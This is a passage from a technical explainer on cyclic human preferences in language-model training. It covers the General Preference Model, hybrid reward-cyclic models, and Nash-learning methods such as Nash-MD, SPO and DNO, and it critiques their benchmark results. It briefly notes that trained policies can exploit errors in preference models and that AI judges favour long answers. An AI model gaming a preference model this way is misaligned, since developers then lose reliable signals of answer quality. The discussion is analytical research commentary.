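The score equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A is therefore the predicted favourite whenever B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Rock, paper, scissors fits this exactly if the three vectors are a third of a turn apart:

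| Option | Vector |
|---|---|
| Rock | (1, 0) |
| Scissors | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Paper | (−0.5, −0.87) |

- Rock over scissors: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- Scissors over paper: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- Paper over rock: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Each option beats the next with 70% probability. Doubling the length of the vectors multiplies the scores by four and raises that probability to 97%.

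The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the second number is always 1. If A = (r(A), 1) and B = (r(B), 1), the score is r(A) × 1 − 1 × r(B), or r(A) − r(B). The vectors then all end on a straight line to one side of the origin, so they can't surround the origin as they would need to for a cycle.

The formula can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences if the vectors have enough dimensions. For an arbitrary pattern among n responses, each vector may need about n dimensions. Zhang and colleagues used between two and eight.

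Unlike the formula, the version they trained fixes every vector's length at 1, weights each pair of dimensions according to the prompt, and divides the score by 0.1 before applying σ. With that division, the rock-paper-scissors vectors give predictions above 99.9%. Fixing the lengths means the two-dimensional version can only approximate a Bradley–Terry model, because the sines of two angles don't add up to the sine of their sum.

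Computing each response's vector separately is efficient, but it means the model can't check the two responses against each other, for instance to detect that they disagree about a date. A model that processes both responses together can make such checks.

### How well the General Preference Model performs

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI rated responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses where, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty, and labelled each pair by the criterion that completed the cycle. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. It scored 100% on all four, while a Bradley–Terry model scored 50.0%, 61.6%, 62.4% and 62.9%.

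Zhang and colleagues compare the scalar model's results to random guessing, which is unfair because no ranking of a three-item cycle can score above 66.7%. Three of the four results are within about five points of that ceiling.

The 100% accuracy shows that the model can store cycles, but not that it can predict them for new prompts. Training made 50 passes over a few hundred examples, and the researchers measured accuracy on the same dataset, though they say they used different pairs. The cycles arise because each label follows a rating on one criterion and the criterion changes from pair to pair, so no person or AI judge expressed them. A scalar model that also received the name of the criterion could fit every label.

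The paper includes two examples meant to show that cycles can occur when the criteria stay constant. In one, three responses (A, B and C) describe an arts centre in Mississippi. The paper argues that A is more accurate than B, that "some evaluators" would prefer B to C, and that others would prefer C to A. This would be a hypothetical cycle across different people. In the paper's own ratings, C has the highest total (17, against 14 for A and 13 for B) and beats each of the others on more criteria than it loses.

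The model also did better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But when *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, by Huang and colleagues, repeated the comparison, most of the gain for the smaller model disappeared:

| Experiment | Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model (best size) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | 7.44 |
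| | 8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | 1.34 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
| | 8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

The base models have 2 billion (2B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters. The main difference is that the 2B Bradley–Terry model scored almost five points higher in the rerun, so the original 7.44-point advantage probably came more from a weak baseline than from the new model.

Any remaining gain can't come from representing cycles, because each RewardBench item is a prompt with one better and one worse response, so the test contains no triads. Even a test with triads would leave little room for improvement. If each prompt had three responses and 5% of triads were cyclic, the best ranking would get one pair wrong in each cyclic triad, so a model that handled every cycle perfectly would gain only 1.7 points of accuracy.

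Zhang and colleagues also used each preference model to train a chatbot, then measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0. The results after three rounds of their own training method were:

| Preference model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| General Preference Model, 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
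| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| General Preference Model, 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The paper reports 12 such comparisons across model sizes, training methods and rounds. The General Preference Model led to a higher raw win rate and longer answers in all 12, but a lower length-adjusted win rate in 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may better capture the value of answers that cover several aspects of a question. That is possible, but AI judges tend to favour long answers, and the length adjustment is meant to correct for this. In a further experiment, they changed the training method to account for length, and the adjusted win rates were almost identical, at 45.55% and 45.51%.

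### Splitting the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of model. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward difference to a skew-symmetric product:

score(A over B) = [r(A) − r(B)] + vₐᵀ W v_b

Here vₐ and v_b are the two responses' vectors, and W is the matrix that makes the product change sign when A and B swap places. The first part is meant to represent the ranking and the second part is meant to represent the cycles, much as HodgeRank divides a set of answers.

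One objection to the General Preference Model is that in two dimensions it can't represent a Condorcet winner above a cycle. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, and D beats all three. D can beat them only if their vectors all lie within half a turn anticlockwise from D's, which is impossible because the vectors of a cycle must surround the origin. A Bradley–Terry model could at least put D first.

Four dimensions are enough for this example. The first two hold the cycle, and in the other two, A, B and C share a position a quarter turn anticlockwise from D. Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no position for an option that beats all its members. This is less limiting than it sounds, because the proof places the same circle in every pair of dimensions. The same preferences would fit into one pair if the vectors were longer, leaving the other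 dimensions free for D. A more complicated cycle that needed every dimension would still cause the problem.

In the hybrid model, raising D's reward is enough to put D above the cycle, though the trained version limits rewards to a fixed range, which has to be wide enough. A slightly larger General Preference Model could express the same preferences, because the reward and a constant could serve as two more entries in its vector. The hybrid's advantage is that it can learn the ranking separately.

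To test this, Huang and colleagues again built cycles from UltraFeedback by switching criteria, and added a fourth response that beat the other three. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned which response was the winner, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. Learning only the winner gives 75% accuracy because three of the six pairs include the winner, and guessing gets half of the other three right on average. The hybrid model learned the winner faster than a four-dimensional General Preference Model and ended up more accurate. The two-dimensional version failed to learn the cycle, as the geometry predicts.

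The results on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark on which models usually pick the best of four responses, are less convincing:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model (best size) | Hybrid (best size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

These gains are about as large as the effect of minor design choices. For example, removing the fixed vector length raised the 8B hybrid's score by 0.58 points but lowered the smaller hybrid's by 0.97. Huang and colleagues stress the hybrid's advantage on questions with several equally good answers. On the 8B model, it scored 74.51% on these and both rivals scored 73.53%, a difference of one question, since all the scores in this category are multiples of 1/102.

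Anyone hoping to use the cyclic part as a measure of how cyclic people's preferences are should be careful. The split is clean only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. The "cyclic" part therefore contains some of the ranking. This can be fixed after training. Let m be the average vector of the responses to a prompt, and write each response's vector as m plus a remainder u. The product then becomes

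uₐᵀ W u_b + [uₐᵀ W m − u_bᵀ W m].

The bracketed term is a difference between two numbers, one for each response, so it belongs with the rewards, and the rest is the cyclic part.

### When the pair changes what people notice

An annotator comparing two answers of similar length may concentrate on accuracy, but when one answer is five times as long as the other, length may be the first thing they notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models such effects by assuming that the log-odds of choosing A over B are

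default + attention × (value of A − value of B).

The values are those the annotator would assign after careful thought. Attention measures how much of the difference between those values the annotator detects in this pair, and the default covers anything else that favours one response, such as its format or position on the screen.

A Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly if attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults. If attention varies, the model generally doesn't fit perfectly, and it may rank the responses wrongly even when every majority is correct. In Xing's example, as in the first section's case of two 51% majorities and one of 95%, the model ranks B above A because B's advantage over C is much easier to see.

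However, uneven attention can't produce a cycle on its own. Without defaults, people choose the better response more than half the time, so the majorities follow the true order. A cycle requires defaults that differ between pairs. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 and attention is 1 throughout. The annotator picks A over B and B over C 73% of the time. Suppose also that A's length puts them off only when they see it next to the much shorter C, which gives that pair a default of −3. The log-odds of A over C are then −3 + 2 = −1, so they pick C 73% of the time. This cycle violates both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, and it would persist if the questions were repeated, even though the annotator's considered values are transitive.

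A preference model should learn such a cycle if its purpose is to predict what annotators will click, but not if its purpose is to find the response they would choose after careful thought. In the second case, a general preference model would reproduce the effect of the distraction. More comparisons of the same kind can't determine which case applies. Xing shows that any set of values fits any set of choice rates if the defaults are free to vary, because each default can be adjusted to offset the mismatch.

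Xing also looked for cyclic structure in votes from Chatbot Arena, treating the chatbots as the items instead of their individual answers. Removing ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). No single score per chatbot fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is only about 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for noise. No individual set of three chatbots showed a clear cycle. These results aren't evidence that anyone's preferences cycle, because the votes pool many people and prompts, and transitive preferences can also fit a Bradley–Terry model badly.

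Recording how long people take to choose might help to separate close calls from differences that are hard to see. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Even the response time gives very little information per question, and the result may not apply to matters of taste, because the task had correct answers.

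### When the data leaves out who is judging, or by what standard

Some of the context that affects a choice, such as the annotator's identity, mood or criterion for judging, never reaches the model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context. A standard reward model combines preferences across hidden contexts by Borda count, which can neglect a minority with strong preferences. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly wealthy users, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave the grant out, although low-income students need the information far more than the other users want to avoid it.

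Their alternative gives each response a range of possible scores. One version uses a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation s:

P(A over B) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like σ, is above a half whenever its input is positive. The predicted favourite is therefore always the response with the higher mean, so this version can't represent a cycle. The other version gives each response a probability for each of several score levels, and can represent one. For example, if the prizes in Butler and Pogrebna's three lotteries were scores, the first lottery would beat the second, the second would beat the third, and the third would beat the first, each more than half the time.

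Such cycles can only be mild. Every draw ranks the responses, so the predicted probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality. In a cycle among three responses where each beats the next with the same probability, that probability therefore can't exceed two thirds. This makes the model better suited to disagreement between annotators than to one person with firm cyclic preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores the responses explained. With the normal distribution, this was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure revealed the mixture of criteria, even though the model was not given labels for them.

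They then tested how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people design to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers:

| Trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, using the lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
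| Score levels, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions helped only when the researchers scored each response by the low end of its range, which penalises responses that do very badly on one of the criteria. This rule again gives each response a single number, so the improvement comes from detecting disagreement, not from representing cycles. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops another probabilistic reward model and shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of it.

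When the context is known, recording it is simpler than inferring it. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting a separate ranked list for each criterion, and a scalar model can learn each ranking. Predicting that people prefer whichever response wins on two of three criteria can then reproduce a cycle. This works only if people combine the criteria in this way, so the developer should compare the predictions with some overall judgements.

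Differences between annotators are harder to recover from anonymous comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the groups within a population, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. Suppose half the annotators in one population rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so distinguishing them requires data that links each person's answers.

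Collecting rankings reveals each annotator's group but can't capture a cycle. If the same annotator instead compares all three pairs, their linked answers show both the group and any cycle.

### Why a more flexible model can't restore what a sort skipped

Even a model that can represent cycles can't learn them from sorted lists alone. Suppose one annotator ranks A, B, C, and another prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the sorting program compares only A with B and B with C, both annotators give the same answers and produce the same list. A model trained on that list alone will make the same prediction about A and C for both annotators, and it will be wrong for one of them.

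If the training data includes inferred labels, the result is worse than a guess, because a flexible model will fit an inferred label such as "A over C" as readily as a scalar model will. Most of the labels from a long sorted list are inferred.

Removing the inferred labels helps only a little. A two-dimensional General Preference Model with vectors of length 1 could fit the two real answers in either of these ways:

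| Angles of A, B and C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0°, 120°, 240° | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The ranking and the cycle fit the recorded answers equally well, so they have the same training loss. Which one the model learns depends on its starting point and on what it has learned from other prompts. A scalar model would always predict A over C, while the flexible model can at least predict either preference.

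A preference model could most realistically learn about cycles from other prompts. Suppose annotators often prefer a slightly longer answer but prefer a short answer to a very long one. A model could learn this pattern from prompts where they compared all three pairs, then apply it to a sorted list for another prompt. Annotators' raw judgments from many sorted lists might also reveal the pattern if different lists happened to include different pairs. Both approaches require the dataset to record which judgments annotators made and which the program inferred.

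None of the experiments with the General Preference Model or the hybrid model tests this on cycles that people actually expressed. A suitable test would have the same annotators compare every pair in small sets of responses twice. The researchers would train a scalar model and a cyclic model on some prompts, then compare their predictions on triads from new prompts where the annotator had given the same cyclic answers both times. The number of such triads may well limit this test. If each prompt had three responses and 2% of triads repeated a cycle, finding 100 such triads would take 5,000 prompts and 30,000 comparisons.

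## Training a policy when no response beats every other

A preference model that represents a cycle can predict which of two responses people will choose, but it doesn't determine which response a language model should give. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each response loses to one of the others. The best-developed proposal is to have the model randomise among responses in proportions that no other policy can beat more than half the time. Small experiments built around cycles show that training can find those proportions. The larger benchmark gains that researchers report for the same methods probably have causes other than the handling of cycles.

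### The preference game

A policy is a model's way of answering. For each prompt, it gives every possible response a probability. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn training into a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and a preference model supplies the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. Averaging over prompts and answers gives P(π over π′), the rate at which policy π beats policy π′. The aim is a policy whose worst result is as good as possible:

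choose π to maximise the minimum, over all π′, of P(π over π′)

Every policy scores 50% against itself, so no policy's worst result can be above 50%. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy scores at least 50% against every other. It is called a Nash policy because two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

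Take the annotator from the HodgeRank example, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. A policy that always gives the same response has an obvious weakness:

| Policy | Best reply | How often the reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 60% |
| Always B | A | 90% |
| Always C | B | 75% |

A mixture can do better. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three responses. For the mixture to be unbeatable, no single response may win more than half the time against it, and in a three-way cycle this means that all three must break even:

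- A beats B by a margin of 0.8 (90% minus 10%) and loses to C by 0.2, so A breaks even when 0.8b = 0.2c, or c = 4b.
- C beats A by 0.2 and loses to B by 0.5, so C breaks even when 0.2a = 0.5b, or a = 2.5b.

The ratio a : b : c is therefore 5 : 2 : 8, and the Nash policy gives A 33% of the time, B 13% and C 53%. B also wins 50% of the time against this policy, since it wins 10% of the time against A, 50% against itself and 75% against C.

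In any three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because the A–B margin is the largest. A has the best average record, winning 65% of its comparisons with the other two, while B and C each win 42.5%. A reward model would therefore put A first, and a policy trained hard enough on its rewards would always answer A. But A's average is high because it beats B by a wide margin, and a policy that always answers C beats one that always answers A 60% of the time.

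### The penalty for leaving the reference model

In practice, Munos and colleagues penalize each player for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. They do this because the preference model tends to be more accurate on the kind of responses the reference model produces, and because developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe. The penalty is a number τ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

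The penalised game always has exactly one equilibrium, in which

probability of y ∝ (reference probability of y) × exp(win rate of y against the policy / τ).

This has the same form as the usual target in reward-based training, except that the reward is a win rate against the policy itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who favour better options without always choosing the best one. The Nash algorithms it discusses are all designed to find this penalised solution.

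If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probabilities, the penalty changes the worked example as follows:

| τ | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 13% | 53% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 13% | 52% | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 15% | 39% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 37% | 31% | 32% | 59.3% |

With a moderate penalty, A overtakes C as the most common answer. The proportions therefore depend on people's preferences, the reference model, and the developer's choice of τ.

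The penalty also has a less discussed benefit. Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy changes smoothly as the population changes, whereas a reward-trained policy can switch abruptly from one response to another. In their example, three groups' combined preferences form a cycle among three responses. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy gives one response 30% of the time and the other two 35% each. The reward-trained policy always gives a single response, and switches to a different one if the first group becomes slightly larger than the others.

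This smoothness holds only while the preferences form a cycle. If the annotator in the worked example picks C over A 51% of the time instead of 60%, the unpenalised Nash policy answers A 38% of the time and C 61%. If the annotator picks C over A 49% of the time, A beats both rivals and the policy always answers A. Telling 51% from 49% takes thousands of judgements, so sampling error could swing an unpenalised policy between these two results. With τ at 0.1, the same change moves the share of A only from 57% to 60%.

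### What the algorithms update

When preferences form a cycle, repeatedly training a policy to beat its current version never settles on the mixture. B is the best reply to C, A is the best reply to B, and C is the best reply to A, so the policy keeps moving from C to B to A and back to C. Smaller training steps slow this cycling but may not stop it. The algorithms differ mainly in how they stop it.

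Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent. At each step:

1. It blends the current policy with the reference model by multiplying powers of their probabilities.
2. It measures how often each response beats this blend.
3. It starts from the blend and raises the probability of responses with high win rates.

Because the reference model stays fixed, blending the policy with it limits how far the policy can drift. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy approaches the penalised equilibrium, with a KL divergence of at most 8/(τ²(T+1)) after T steps, where τ is the penalty weight. Making the penalty ten times smaller therefore requires about a hundred times as many steps for the same guarantee. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, which a neural network can't do. The version for language models samples one response from the policy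 and one from the blend, and uses the preference model's comparison of the two as the reward.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a second player. Because the game is the same for both sides, one policy can play against itself. The method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several responses, compares them with one another and rewards each according to its share of wins. Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the policy on these rewards. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training, and the latest policy may still be cycling.

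These rewards are single numbers, but they can represent a cycle of preferences because they change with the policy. In the worked example, C has the highest reward while the policy mostly answers A, and B has the highest reward once the policy mostly answers C. An ordinary reward model's scores stay the same as the policy changes.

Wu and colleagues gave the same name to a language-model method, usually shortened to SPPO. It also estimates each response's win rate against the current policy, but replaces reinforcement learning with a regression. The regression's target for the change in a response's log-probability is a constant times the difference between its win rate and one half, so responses that win more than half their comparisons become more likely and those that win less than half become less likely.

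Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues, works with pairs. In its theoretical form, training adjusts the policy until the difference between two responses' changes in log-probability matches the difference in their win rates. The practical form is much simpler, and Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt it from the published description:

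1. The current model writes several responses to a prompt, and a stronger "teacher" model adds one of its own.
2. An AI annotator gives each response a score.
3. The program keeps pairs whose scores differ by a large enough margin and mixes in some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. It trains the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

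Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that this version lacks the theory's guarantees. It also loses the original reason for using a game. The training pairs for each prompt are derived from one score per response, so, like a sorted list, they can't contain a cycle.

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) trains a policy without estimating win rates. For each labelled pair, it measures the log-probability gap between winner and loser relative to both the current policy and the reference model, and moves that gap towards a fixed target. Its labels can come from a pairwise preference model, so its training data can contain preference cycles.

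Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 tries to reach the equilibrium faster or remove the fixed penalty. Extragradient and optimistic methods, such as EGPO and ONPO, predict the next step before each update, which damps the circling. Proximal-point methods solve a penalised game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat, so the original reference gradually loses influence. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a policy's remaining weakness by how much the best opponent could beat it by in the penalised game.

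MNPO changes the game by adding more players, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) builds on it to train image generators. DSPPO, the self-play method in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, changes the preference signal during training. It starts mainly with the reward part of the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model and brings in the cyclic part later, on the theory that a policy should learn broad differences in quality first.

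### Tests on cyclic preferences

Swamy and colleagues tested their method, SPO, on three options and three groups of people, each group with transitive preferences. Pooling the groups in different proportions gave different cycles, and the researchers could calculate the right mixture of options for each. SPO learned almost exactly that mixture across these cases. The comparison method typically settled on a single option, even though its reward model kept learning from new comparisons throughout training, which in principle might have let it follow the cycle.

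They also built a cycle into a simulated four-legged robot's task. The winner depended on the direction in which the robot finished, and each direction lost to those just ahead of it. The symmetrical solution is to finish in every direction equally often. During training, the robot's finishing points went round in full circles, so the policy favoured a particular direction at any one moment and matched the solution only on average, which is all the guarantee covers.

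*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* repeated the three-option test with a language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The prompt always asked for a favourite colour, and the training data were 2,048 simulated choices between red, green and blue. When three equal groups had rankings that formed a cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while reward-based training produced green every time. Nothing in the data favoured green, but training amplified a small accidental difference in reward.

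The same study tested the example in which three out of five people put blue first but red has more wins overall. SPO almost always answered blue, and reward-based training answered red. When green was removed from the options, reward-based training switched to blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed.

These results show that the training works when the preferences really cycle and the options are few, but they don't cover paragraphs of text, where a policy may never produce the same response twice, or cycles in real annotators' preferences.

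### General benchmark gains

The larger experiments compare whole methods on ordinary tasks, and none isolates prompts on which preferences cycle.

| Method | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Beats a reward-trained model on 59.8% of summaries | Best of 12 variants, and a different kind of preference model |
| DNO, Llama 3.1 8B | Length-adjusted win rate rises from 31.7% to 45.3% | The same AI wrote model answers, scored responses and judged the test |
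| INPO, Llama 3 8B | Length-adjusted win rate of 42.6% | Repeated training on the model's own fresh responses |
| DSPPO | Length-adjusted win rate of up to 44.75% | Best setting, with a new preference model and a training schedule |

The win rates for the last three methods come from AlpacaEval 2.0, but with different judges and opponents, so they don't rank the methods.

The first figure is still cited as the main result for Nash learning, including in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field. Munos and colleagues trained 12 variants, and only five beat the reward-trained model. The best variant used a blend with 12.5% weight on the reference model. Raising that weight to 25% cut the win rate to 51.9%. Plain self-play scored 48.9%, and training only to beat the original model, with no self-play, scored 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say the experiment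 was meant to show how to implement the method, not to prove it superior.

The results include a cycle among the trained models. Reward-based training beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat one of the averaged policies 51.2% of the time, and that policy beat reward-based training 51.0% of the time. The cycle could easily be noise with margins this small. The 12.5% variant also beat all the other models.

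Tsai and colleagues report several reasons for caution about their 13.6-point gain. GPT-4o supplied the teacher's responses, scored the candidates and judged the final test, and they cite research in which judges favoured models trained on data from the same source. Every result comes from a single run. Removing the teacher's responses, removing the replay of older pairs or accepting only pairs that the teacher won each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, while the number of responses sampled per prompt had little effect. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from learning from a stronger model. They also note that a similar model trained with SimPO, a purely transitive method, scored 44.7% on the public version of the benchmark, so a score in this range is not evidence that a method has learned cyclic preferences.

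### What the Nash target guarantees

The strongest results describe the policy that training aims for, assuming accurate preferences and a negligible penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the Nash policy gives a single response if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner. When there is no Condorcet winner, it randomises over at least three responses, all from the Smith set. A policy trained on a reward model is not guaranteed to have either property.

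A response in the Smith set can still get zero probability. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four responses all belong to one cyclic group, but the policy produces three of them a third of the time each and never produces the fourth. The excluded response beats one of the others, but it wins only 44% of the time against the mixture of all three.

Liu and colleagues present randomisation as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that a panel of annotators is less likely to have a Condorcet winner as the number of responses grows, so the policy will almost certainly stay mixed. With three annotators, the chance of a winner is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses roughly halves it.

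But like their theorem on majority cycles, this result describes a small panel's votes. Under the Luce model, the whole population still has a Condorcet winner, and a policy trained on accurate population-wide preferences would always give that response. The diversity in the theorem comes from asking only a few people, so it would disappear with better data.

The Nash policy also fails to protect a minority when a Condorcet winner exists. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 40% prefer B, the policy answers A every time. An alternative goal, called preference matching, is for the policy to answer A 60% of the time and B 40%. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no payoff defined as a smooth, learnable function of the pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even when the Bradley–Terry model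 describes the preferences perfectly.

Shi and colleagues also work out which payoffs keep the good properties. Replace each win rate t with a payoff Ψ(t). If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the policy stays inside the Smith set exactly when two conditions hold:

- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2), so that one side's gain is the other's loss
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t is below 1/2, so that losing is worse than drawing.

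Many payoffs keep the policy inside the Smith set, including the log-odds of winning, but they give different mixtures. In the worked example, win rates give A, B and C shares of 33%, 13% and 53%, while log-odds give 30%, 11% and 59%. A payoff that counts only which response wins, and not by how much, gives each a third. Theory therefore constrains which responses a policy may use much more than how often it should use each.

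The same theorem can describe errors in a trained preference model, by treating Ψ as the distortion between people's real preferences and the model's predictions. To find a Condorcet winner, the model only has to get each majority right, however badly it misjudges the size. To stay in the Smith set in general, its predictions for A over B and B over A must also add up to 100%. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't ensure this. (The General Preference Model and the hybrid model do, by construction.)

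*Jackpot!* proves that the mixture that Nash learning aims for is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in 1984. The rule uses voters' preferences to find a lottery over the candidates that no other lottery beats on average. Forced choices between two options still lead to the same lottery if people who have no preference pick at random.

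Voting theorists like maximal lotteries for reasons that also apply to text. Adding a near-copy of a candidate doesn't change the other candidates' chances, whereas a reward model's favourite can change when the data contain many paraphrases of one response. Removing a response that the lottery never picks doesn't change the other responses' chances either, but removing one that it does pick can change them greatly. Without B, the policy in the worked example would always answer C, because C beats A.

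### Should a policy honour a cycle?

The simplest objection is that a cycle may be a mistake. Someone who ranks A, B, C but sometimes errs will produce a few cyclic triads, and a Nash policy trained on one of them would answer A only a third of the time. Repeated judgements correct this, because errors below 50% don't reverse a long-run majority, but projects that collect one label per pair don't get this benefit. The policy also needs only the majorities that involve the best response to be right. When Swamy and colleagues reversed labels at random, SPO matched reward-based training on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, probably because a reward model averages out noise. A reward model is the better choice when cycles are mostly error.

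A second problem is that a preference model or an AI judge usually takes the place of people in the game, because training needs far more comparisons than people can supply. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, stress that such models learn from limited data, and that training steers a policy towards the responses they overvalue. Munos and colleagues hoped that dropping the reward model might reduce this kind of exploitation, but a policy can also exploit the errors of a trained preference model. A Nash policy would also randomise over cycles in an AI judge's own preferences, including those caused by the order of the answers.

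Formenti and colleagues suggest making use of this problem by training two language models to search for comparisons on which several preference models disagree, so that people can label those next. In small experiments with a simulated judge, this method found more comparisons that the preference models ranked the wrong way round. It's a sensible use of scarce human judgements, but it improves the preference models rather than making it safe to train a policy with a flawed one.

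Randomising answers may itself be a drawback. Two people who ask the same medical question could get different advice, and the 50% guarantee holds on average, not for each user's answer. In the worked example, over half of users would get C, although the annotator prefers B to C 75% of the time. Defenders can reply that language models already randomise, and that the policy would consistently give the best answer to any question that clearly has one, because that answer would be a Condorcet winner.

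Formenti and colleagues mention a deterministic alternative by Pásztor and colleagues, in which one policy answers first and the other sees that answer before replying. Randomising no longer helps the first player. Leaving penalties aside, its best choice is the response whose worst defeat is narrowest, which in the worked example is A. But this rule can pick a response outside the Smith set. If A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time, and all three beat D 51% of the time, the first player should choose D, because it loses to each of them by only 51% to 49%.

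When a cycle comes from pooling different people's preferences, tailoring responses to each user is often better than randomising. Ann, Ben and Chloe each have a different favourite, and a Nash policy gives each of them that favourite a third of the time. A model that knew who was asking could give it every time. Randomising makes the most sense when the model can't tell users apart, or when a single person's preferences themselves cycle.

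The last, practical objection is that training a policy on a game is harder than training it on a fixed reward. The target changes as the policy improves, and estimating win rates takes several responses and many comparisons per prompt. Comparing every pair among five responses takes ten comparisons, while a reward model scores them in five runs. Self-play avoids keeping a second model in memory. DNO comes close to ordinary pairwise training, but it does so by replacing comparisons with scores, which removes cycles. Tsai and colleagues also tried SPPO, and it made the model worse. They tuned only the learning rate and draw no conclusion about the method, but the result suggests that these methods need care to work.

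### Nash training on sorted comparisons

None of these experiments compares Nash training on sorted human comparisons with training on independently sampled ones, though the theory already makes the expected result fairly clear for a single sorted list.

Suppose all of a preference model's training labels come from one completed list without ties. The top response beats all the others, so it is a Condorcet winner according to the labels, whatever the annotator's real preferences. By the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the Nash policy for those responses always gives the top one. A reward model trained on the same list would also rank it first, so the developer would spend more on Nash training and still aim at the same response. If the annotator's preferences are cyclic, which response that is depends on the order in which the items arrived.

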